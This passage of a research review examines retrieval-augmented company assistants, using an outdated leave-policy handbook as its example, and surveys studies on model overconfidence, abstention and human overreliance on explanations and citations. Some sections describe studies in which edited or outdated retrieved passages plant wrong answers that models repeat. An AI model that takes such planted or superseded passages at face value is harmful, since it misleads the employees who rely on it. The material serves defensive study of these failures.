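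The definition deliberately allows sufficient passages to contain a wrong answer, so the handbook alone is sufficient for the leave question. If the search also returns the HR page, and nothing in either passage shows which one applies, the two together are insufficient, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory or inconclusive information as a failure. A sufficiency check could catch the problem, but only if the search finds both documents.

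Models are also poor at recognizing on their own that a document is outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official medical, legal, software or platform guidance was reversed. In one test, GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without documents, then got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document per question. The researchers didn't measure confidence, but the result suggests that a model's own knowledge gives little protection against outdated documents.

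The next test gave four open models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the document was in force the first time and out of date the second. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B did so in at least 47. Marking a handbook "2022" may therefore help much less than marking it "not valid after January 2025".

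### Confidence in its own answers

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and the models then rated how likely it was to be correct.

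Models gave the same answer a higher confidence rating when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. The average difference was 18 percentage points when models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so their ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the models' own, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% for those presented as users'.

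The remedy needs no training. After the assistant drafts "5 days", the developer can send a separate request that presents the draft as a user's answer and asks how likely it is to be correct. In experiments, this consistently improved calibration, but none of them used retrieved documents. With company records, the second request should include the passages and their dates, because a model given only the handbook will probably approve "10 days" whether the answer is presented as its own or a user's.

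Models can also be overconfident about well-known subjects. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama tracked how well known a subject was more closely than whether the model knew the fact in question. Claude's confidence tracked both about equally. An assistant might therefore sound surer about a familiar subject, such as annual leave, than about an obscure internal project, regardless of the quality of the records on each.

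### Estimating confidence outside the answer

A developer can calculate a confidence score from the search results or from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for one. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) do both in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*. They start with questions whose source documents they know and choose a search-score threshold that 90% of the correct passages exceed. For new questions, the system discards every passage below the threshold. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a limit with a known error rate.

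If new questions resemble the old ones, about 90% of the correct passages that the search returns should pass the threshold. The paper also treats this as a 90% guarantee that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source, which doesn't follow. A threshold low enough to admit nine out of ten correct passages could also admit any number of wrong ones, and it would easily admit the handbook.

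The filter improved results on some of the 13 datasets and made them much worse on others. On a set of expert questions, it raised the share of answers that a judging model rated consistent from 53% to 59.5%. It lowered that share from 65% to 50% on a set of financial questions, where the search had often failed to find the right passage. Geissler and colleagues therefore advise checking how often at least one passage passes the threshold before using the filter. If the rate is well below 90%, the filter is unsuitable for the collection.

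Their system then checks the answer by recording, as the language model writes, how much attention (the weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text) goes to each retrieved passage and how much to the words already written. A small classifier uses this pattern to predict whether the answer is factually consistent, and can detect inconsistent answers with a success rate of up to 77%. Like any check of groundedness, it would approve "10 days" from the handbook.

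ERA, from Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, looks for conflict between the retrieved passages and the model's memory. For each of the two, it estimates a belief that the answer is supported (*s*) and a belief that it is unsupported (*u*), with the rest left as uncertainty. The conflict score is

κ = *s*(memory) × *u*(passages) + *u*(memory) × *s*(passages)

Suppose memory strongly supports an answer (*s* = 0.8, *u* = 0.1) and the passages don't (*s* = 0.2, *u* = 0.7). The score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. During training, ERA gives extra weight to cases with a high score and solid retrieved evidence, so the model learns when to answer and when to reply "I don't know".

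For the leave question, the model's memory would be almost entirely uncertain, perhaps with *s* and *u* both at 0.1. Even if the passages strongly supported an answer (*s* = 0.9, *u* = 0.05), κ would be only about 0.1. κ would stay low however badly the handbook and the HR page disagreed, because ERA doesn't compare documents with each other.

### Stating a number, sampling answers or declining

Shin and colleagues also compared ERA with simpler methods on three sets of general-knowledge questions. One method asks the model to assess its own answer in words. Another, called self-consistency, generates several answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence. A third, DTA, trains the model to decline when the evidence is insufficient. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

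| Method | Right answers, as a share of those attempted | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment in words | 34% | 1% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 49% | 56% |
| Training to decline (DTA) | 54% | 60% |
| ERA | 68% | 76% |

Self-assessment was almost useless for deciding when to decline, at least in a model this small. Sampling did much better, but it takes several times as much compute, and in the NOVA tests averaging the confidence of three samples improved ECE for only two of the four models. Sampling only measures whether a model repeats its answer, and a model that reads the same handbook five times will probably say "10 days" five times. Repeating the search with different wording would be a better test, since it might bring up the HR page.

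Declining more often can also mean declining questions that could have been answered. Only about half of the questions that ERA declined were unanswerable. Hossain and colleagues report better figures for EvidentialRAG, the system that measures disagreement among passages. About 73% of its refusals were justified, compared with 55% for Corrective RAG, and it refused 68% of the questions it should have, compared with 48%.

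*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) defines a calibrated agent as one that answers if, and only if, its evidence is clear and sufficient. An outdated document can meet that standard. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with either no useful passage or one he had edited to support a wrong answer. When told to decline if the information was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions with no useful passage but 41.6% of those with a misleading one. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error.

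Asking the models to reason first changed little. Comparing each answer with what the model would say without any documents cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also threw out many right answers and would seldom help with company rules the model has never seen.

When the retrieved passages were insufficient, the larger models Joren and colleagues tested often answered wrongly. But models were also right in 35% to 62% of such cases, so declining all of them would have lost many right answers. The researchers therefore combined a label for whether the passages were sufficient with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions answered, the share of right answers rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

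If an assistant can't tell which leave limit applies, it can decline to choose and still give the employee the HR page, the handbook and the date of each. These help the employee settle the matter more than "55% confident" does.

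## Experiments on fluent answers and overreliance

Giving an employee the HR page, the handbook and their dates helps only if the employee reads them. Few experiments have tested this with company assistants. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to AI advisors that speak for an organisation, including employers' knowledge tools, and found few direct studies of how people handle these advisors' errors. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering factual questions with a chatbot's help. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people followed a wrong answer, but few measured whether people doubted or tried to check it.

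### Watching people use ChatGPT

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people each ask ChatGPT three questions while thinking aloud. Each question had one right answer; one was whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open ChatGPT's sources, but could not search the web.

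ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in the remaining case it gave no answer. Participants agreed with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. Their average confidence was 5.97 out of 7 when they accepted a right answer and 6.15 when they accepted a wrong one.

Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One participant accepted a calculation based on the wrong size of Go board until they saw the mistake by checking the sources. With so few participants, these figures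 are only suggestive, and Kim and colleagues used them mainly to decide what to test in a larger experiment.

### Explanations and sources tested separately

In that experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations, so Theta was right half the time, though nobody told them this.

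| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible.

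Company assistants usually give both an explanation and sources. When people got both, they accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 78.2% they accepted when they got neither. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people judge it. The last column of the table fits this view. An employee who has no further questions is unlikely to ask whether HR has replaced the handbook.

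Removing explanations could still do more harm than good. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in this experiment, people would end up with the right answer about 74% of the time with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would give the best results only if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a more accurate assistant.

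### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 did every time they could. Participants opened at least one source 26% of the time when Theta supplied them. The rate was 64% in the think-aloud study, where the setting may have made people more careful.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time. Those who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, and people without sources 19.5%. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose whether to open sources, and those who did may have been more careful or already had doubts.

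People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened sources and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. An extra minute is worth spending to avoid a payroll mistake, but most people didn't open sources even in a study with little else to do.

### Sources help only when they are right

The main limit in applying this experiment to company records is that its sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues obtained them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and produced the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why a false answer was correct. Participants could therefore find the correct answer by opening a source beneath a wrong one. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

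The leave question reverses this situation, because the handbook confirms the wrong limit. (Irrelevant or invented citations are a different problem, because opening one can show that it doesn't support the answer.)

Theta's correct answers are therefore the closest match in the experiment, since their sources also tended to support what Theta said. Without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with these answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50. If an outdated document has the same effect, citing the handbook would lead more employees to accept the wrong limit. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that poor sources could do harm by making responses look more trustworthy.

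### Contradictions that readers can see

Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

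In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by assigning contradictions at random. They gave 604 people the same kind of questions, with explanations but no sources. People agreed with 85.2% of consistent responses and 62.3% of contradictory ones. Whether Theta was right made no statistically reliable difference. Readers who didn't know the answer could still notice a contradiction, but they accepted most contradictory responses.

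Some participants first watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos didn't change how often people agreed with Theta overall, but those who saw the "machines" video accepted fewer of the contradictory responses, about 57%.

A company assistant removes this clue if it leaves out disagreements among the records. If it mentioned both leave limits, the effect might be larger or smaller, because an answer that reports a conflict between two documents doesn't contradict itself.

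### Length and detail

Adding an explanation makes an answer longer and more detailed, and gives the reader more polished prose. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) partly separated them in experiments with 301 people, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct.

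People who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers independently varied the length of the response and the confidence of its wording, with three levels of each. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long responses and 24 to 34 for short ones. The briefest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People trusted longer responses more but were no better at judging whether they were correct, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long responses and 0.57 for the briefest.

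This experiment separates the effect of length from that of confident wording, but not from that of detail, because the longer responses also gave more reasons. To separate length from detail, researchers would need to compare a detailed response with one padded to the same length with empty sentences. Whichever is responsible, a paragraph about the handbook's leave rules may seem more reliable than "10 days" even though both come from the same outdated page.

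### Confident wording and stated probabilities

Steyvers and colleagues found that, at every length, the wording of an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it. Confidence was highest when the wording was "sure", lower when it was "somewhat sure" and lowest when it was "not sure".

The researchers then analysed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing data, so no participant had used an assistant that adjusted its wording to match its confidence.

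Judging the model more accurately didn't improve participants' answers, because they rarely knew what to choose instead. When they overrode the model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An employee who doubts an assistant's answer about the carry-over limit can at least ask HR.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that people read plain statements as confident assertions, even without phrases such as "I am sure". The effect of confident phrases may depend on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual people read such phrases in English and in another language, then decided whether to rely on the model. The researchers estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on confident phrases by how often models were overconfident.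 The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure, so an international company should test its assistant's wording in each language it uses.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, studied stated confidence given without an explanation. They had 1,364 people answer ten yes-or-no questions and estimate how likely they were to be right. Participants could then revise both their answers and their confidence. One group got no new information, another saw a model's answers, and a third saw both the model's answers and its stated probability of being right. The table covers the 1,161 people in the main analysis.

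| What people saw before revising | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Rise in overconfidence compared with no new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | – |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 4.2 points |
| Model's answer and probability | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 7.6 points |

Seeing the model's answer improved people's accuracy, but it raised their confidence more. Also showing them the probability raised confidence further without significantly improving accuracy again. The model replied only yes or no, so the fluency, length and detail of its answer can't explain the rise in confidence. Some overconfidence therefore comes just from seeing that an AI model has given an answer.

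The probabilities were much too high. On these questions, GPT-4o's probabilities averaged 94%, but it was right 68% of the time. Llama 3.1's averaged 85%, and it was right 62% of the time. The experiment therefore shows only that badly calibrated probabilities do harm. Together with the results on matched wording, it suggests that readers tend to follow the confidence a model expresses, so a company should show a percentage only after checking it against known answers from its own records.

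A moderately high probability may also falsely reassure employees. When the models stated a probability between 80% and 90%, seeing the answer and the number didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by 16 points. People who were unsure of their own answers gained the most accuracy from the models and also became more overconfident, while those who were sure changed little. Most employees who ask an assistant about leave probably do so because they are unsure of the answer.

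### Persuasive style

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found less effect from style. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the facts of each case and GPT-4o's prediction. Some people got no explanation, while others read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The three explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, so comparing them comes closer to isolating style, although the extreme version also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

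The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and the researchers found no evidence of a substantial effect on calibration. But people followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extra agreement came largely from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase agreement further, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. The neutral explanations are the most relevant to company assistants, which usually write in a neutral tone.

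The calibration result conflicts less with the findings on length than it first appears to. Marusich and colleagues measured calibration by how steeply accuracy rose with confidence, so an explanation that made people equally surer of every decision would not change that slope. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer responses raised confidence without changing how well people separated right answers from wrong ones.

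Participants in the 2026 experiment also had two advantages over most employees: they could see the facts behind each prediction, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. An employee who acts on the 10-day limit may not discover the mistake until HR rejects the request months later.

*Quality Without Usefulness*, from Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), reports 2,730 judgements made by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rather than by people. Well-written explanations of energy forecasts raised the models' stated confidence without making their judgements more accurate, and made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. These results seem to support the case against explanations, but they don't show how employees would react. When a company uses a second model to check its assistant's answers, that model may do better if it sees the claim and the source passages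 without the assistant's explanation.

### Fluency on its own

None of these experiments compared a fluent answer with a clumsy one that had the same length, detail and stated confidence. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) lists the fluent, authoritative style of AI answers among the factors that future experiments should vary. The direct evidence on fluency still comes from older studies of legibility and rhyme, which used short statements instead of AI answers.

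A suitable experiment would give employees the same outdated leave rule in a polished version and an awkward one, with the same facts, length and link to the handbook. If both versions misled equally many people, making the assistant's prose plainer would do little good, and the company would do better to focus on the information the answer gives about the handbook.

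## Experiments on spotting weak or false sources

Details about a source protect an employee only if they help the employee recognise a bad one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations of documents that don't exist from citations of real documents that don't support the claim. In company files, a citation can also point to a document that supports the claim but no longer applies.

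| Problem | Source cited for "10 days" | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False | A handbook that doesn't exist | Trying to open it |
| Irrelevant | The parking rules | Reading it |
| Outdated | The 2022 handbook | Finding the newer HR page, or asking HR |

Researchers have mostly tested false and irrelevant sources, which an employee can spot just by following the link, but spotting an outdated source usually takes information from somewhere else. Company assistants should also rarely cite documents that don't exist, because they link to passages the search has returned.

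### Random citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that Google returned for the text of the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a small number, and its web address showed only when the participant hovered over it.

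Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. These effects are modest. Participants also trusted answers to factual questions 0.37 points more than other answers, a difference about as large as the effect of valid citations.

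Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their data only weakly support this. Their figures imply that random citations raised ratings by about 0.1 points over no citations, and they didn't test whether that gain differs from zero. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings puts its standard error at about 0.11, so the gain could easily be chance. Their only direct comparison with uncited answers is limited to answers whose random citations people had checked. Those averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and that difference could also be chance.

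The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although some people probably rate everything highly. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice as large. The gain from valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between valid and random citations would not.

Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Moving the mouse over a citation was enough to count as a check. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, and people who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one.

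People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but this is a correlation. Doubt may have led them to check, or the web address may have lowered their trust. Some answers may also have been weak enough to cause both. Checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower people's ratings of later answers, as it might have if they had decided the chatbot was careless with sources.

### One bad link in an answer

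Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment a week later, with 4,927 people who roughly matched the US adult population. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search feature, to questions such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers alone, and another saw them with clickable references. Other groups saw them with coloured highlighting, the percentage of users who found the information helpful, or a general explanation of how the AI search works.

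Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants used the same scale to rate how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References, compared with none | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link, compared with all links valid | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
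| Highlighting, compared with none | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Orange highlighting only, compared with orange and green | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Negative user feedback, compared with positive | −0.213 | −0.286 |

References raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is probably real, since repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups produced an effect as large only about 3% of the time.

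Readers may have little reason to trust an answer more because it cites sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship across six chatbots between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. However, six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship.

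To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken link (for five questions) or a link to an irrelevant page (for two). Each person in the reference group saw three answers with a bad link, and trust in those answers was almost the same as in answers with valid links. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. The test doesn't fully support this, because they changed only one link per answer and left any others valid.

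Two of Google's original answers were faulty, and the researchers left them unchanged. The answer about fighting inflation listed measures against deflation and cited an article on how governments fight deflation, but references still significantly raised trust in it. The answer about vaccines misreported the ages for which its source recommended a booster, and references made no significant difference to trust in it. The inflation answer is better evidence that people miss irrelevant sources than the replaced links are, because the article's title was enough to reveal the problem.

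### Why the two experiments differ

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted random citations less than valid ones, while those in Li and Aral's experiment barely reacted to a bad link. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues made a larger change. Every citation their random group saw was random, whereas Li and Aral's participants saw one bad link in an answer and had to open it to discover that it was bad.

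Few people can have opened the bad link. The reference group made only about a third of a click more per page than the group with plain answers, and that figure counts every click on the page. If an answer had four links and people opened one of them, at random, on a third of the pages, they would open the bad link on one page in twelve. Even if finding it lowered their trust by a quarter of a point, average trust would fall by only about 0.02, which is close to what Li and Aral measured. Their result therefore shows that a bad link does little damage to average trust across all readers, but not that people who open one ignore the problem.

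Readers may also assume that a broken link once worked and was not maintained. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites earlier work that found more than 70% of web links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the content originally cited. Readers who are used to dead links have little reason to suspect that an AI system invented one. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the web address alone could reveal a mismatch, and participants may have known what kind of site to expect because they had written the questions themselves.

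But low checking rates also cast doubt on Ding and colleagues' result. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it. If the roughly 90% of answers that nobody checked were unaffected, the checked answers would have to drop by about 2.7 points to produce the average drop of 0.27. Checked answers with random citations were only about 0.6 points below the average expected with valid citations, which would explain less than a quarter of the average drop. The rest may come from chance differences between the people in the two groups, in which case the experiments' results hardly conflict.

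Later evidence also suggests that readers seldom look at references. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

### Highlighting doubtful claims

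Li and Aral used highlighting that participants could see without clicking. They marked statements with valid references in green, and claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online in orange. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours showed whether other sources agreed with a statement, not how confident the model was, although Li and Aral call this "uncertainty highlighting".

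Some highlighted answers had both colours and others only orange. Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust in both cases, but their tables suggest that the fall came almost entirely from the orange-only answers. Trust was 0.157 points lower for highlighted answers overall than for plain ones, and 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. These figures imply that showing both colours had almost no effect, raising trust by about 0.01 points if half of the highlighted answers were orange-only, or lowering it by about 0.04 points if a third were. No answer had green alone, so the experiment can't show whether marking well-supported statements raises trust.

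Lower trust in the orange-only answers may have been the right reaction, since the evidence on the orange claims was conflicting. But Li and Aral measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they trusted the right ones. People also spent about 5 seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one. They seem to have relied on the colour to judge the claims, and they had no references to show them what the conflict was.

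For the leave question, marking "10 days" orange would be useful if the search had also found the HR page. If the search had found only the handbook, or several copies of it, the same rule would mark "10 days" green.

The percentages of satisfied users affected trust even though they were unrelated to accuracy. The researchers drew them at random, from 5% to 35% for negative feedback and from 65% to 95% for positive feedback. The difference in trust between positive and negative feedback was more than twice as large as the effect of references. An assistant that displays how many colleagues liked an answer could therefore make a wrong answer look reliable if many people liked it. The general explanation of how AI search works made no significant difference.

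### Telling readers what is wrong

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested notes that stated an answer's weakness. In September 2025, 21 crowd workers read pairs of answers to 30 questions and chose the answer they trusted more in each pair. One answer drew on relevant passages. The other came from a language model's memory with no source, or from passages that covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers judged each pair first without notes, then with a truthful note on each answer.

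Without notes, workers chose the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 comparisons, or 28%. With notes, they chose it in 165, or 55%. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. The rest of the increase came from comparisons where they had first trusted both answers equally.

| What the note described | Comparisons, out of 100, that switched to the better answer |
|---|---|
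| Which source supported each statement | 27 |
| Which passages supported the answer as a whole | 23 |
| Which parts of the topic the answer left out | 19 |

The questions differed among the three types of note, so the table doesn't show which type works best. The notes also left workers little to spot for themselves, because they could state plainly that an answer lacked a source. One note read that the response "has no traceable origin". Yet in 135 of the 300 comparisons, workers didn't prefer the better-sourced answer. Their comments suggest two reasons. Some found the weaker answer clearer or more practical, and some thought that sources didn't matter for questions of taste. The second reason wouldn't apply to a question about a leave limit, but an employee might well prefer a clear "10 days" to a careful answer about two documents.

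Six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, which also weakens the evidence. No control group judged the pairs twice without notes, so some workers may have changed their minds because they looked again or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. A better-sourced answer isn't always the correct one, since a model can answer correctly from memory.

A matching note for the leave question would say, "HR replaced this handbook in January 2025." The experiment gives some reason to think employees would act on it. But Łajewska and Balog could write truthful notes because they had created the weak answers themselves. A company assistant could write the handbook note only if it had a record of the replacement.

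### What people notice when they read the source

To notice that a source doesn't support an answer, a reader has to open the source and compare it with the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) focused on the comparison in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs from it, and a third saw an explanation by an AI model that the researchers had told to justify the answer. They excluded and replaced people who seldom opened the material provided to their group.

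The table's middle columns follow from the average scores that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Material | Judgements that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% | 33 |
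| AI explanation | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% | 25 |

The overall scores did not differ significantly, but the mistakes people made differed greatly depending on what they were shown. With the AI explanation, people accepted most of the wrong answers, much as explanations raised agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People who could read the original text caught about three-quarters or more of the errors. The three paragraphs worked nearly as well as the full article and took less time, although the full article may have been more reliable for lists and summaries.

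These participants knew their job was to find errors, which may explain why they did so much better than people in the other experiments. They also had to check only whether the article supported the answer, and an answer of "10 days" taken from the 2022 handbook would pass that check.

The software chose the three paragraphs by looking for text that shared words with the question and the answer, which creates another problem for company records. If the answer were "10 days", this method would favour passages from the handbook, and perhaps its copies, over the HR page that contradicts them. To find evidence against that answer, the software would also need to search for limits other than 10 days.

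### Real, relevant and out of date

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers notice that a real, relevant source is outdated, a draft or superseded. Companies face this problem when a search returns only the superseded document, which Sun and colleagues warn can happen. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research on showing sources uses general-knowledge or fact-checking questions, which differ from people's questions about their own circumstances.

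Researchers could feasibly test at work whether employees can spot outdated pages. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a pilot in which 55 employees sent about 4,000 questions in a month to an assistant that cited internal documents such as wikis and policy manuals. The pilot didn't test this, but a similar one could base some answers on superseded documents and others on old but valid ones, with safeguards so that nobody acted on a wrong rule. It would need both kinds, because an employee who rejects everything old would catch the superseded documents but also reject rules that still apply.

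Readers will probably find it difficult to spot weak or false sources, because the quality of an answer is a poor guide to the quality of its sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), web-based answers with sources flagged as untrustworthy were no worse than other web-based answers in fluency, topicality or scope. Only the reviewers' overall judgement of whether an answer was fit to publish reflected part of the problem with the sources.

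Dates are less useful than they seem for judging whether a document still applies. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) observes that a recent publication date doesn't establish that the information is still current. A company may also leave a sound rule unchanged for years, so an old date doesn't establish that a document is obsolete. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone changed language models' answers only modestly, and nobody seems to have measured how much they change an employee's judgement.

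Retracted research papers pose a similar problem, because a paper's original text doesn't mention its later retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. In more than 80% of cases, each model said that the paper had not been retracted. The models worked offline, so they couldn't look up the retraction notices, much like an employee reading the handbook without access to the HR page.

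The closest study involving people is about law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 contract disputes under Indian law, adapted from established cases with the names and dates removed. Ten concerned court orders to carry out a contract, an area of law amended in 2018. ChatGPT got 70% of these right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The chatbots scored 80% to 100% on each of two sets of questions about long-established rules. The comparison is rough because each set had ten questions, so a single answer is worth 10 percentage points.

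One of the legal complications resembles a superseded company policy. In 2022, India's Supreme Court ruled that the amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. A student who looked up the 2022 case would find a real decision by the right court, supporting an answer that is no longer reliable.

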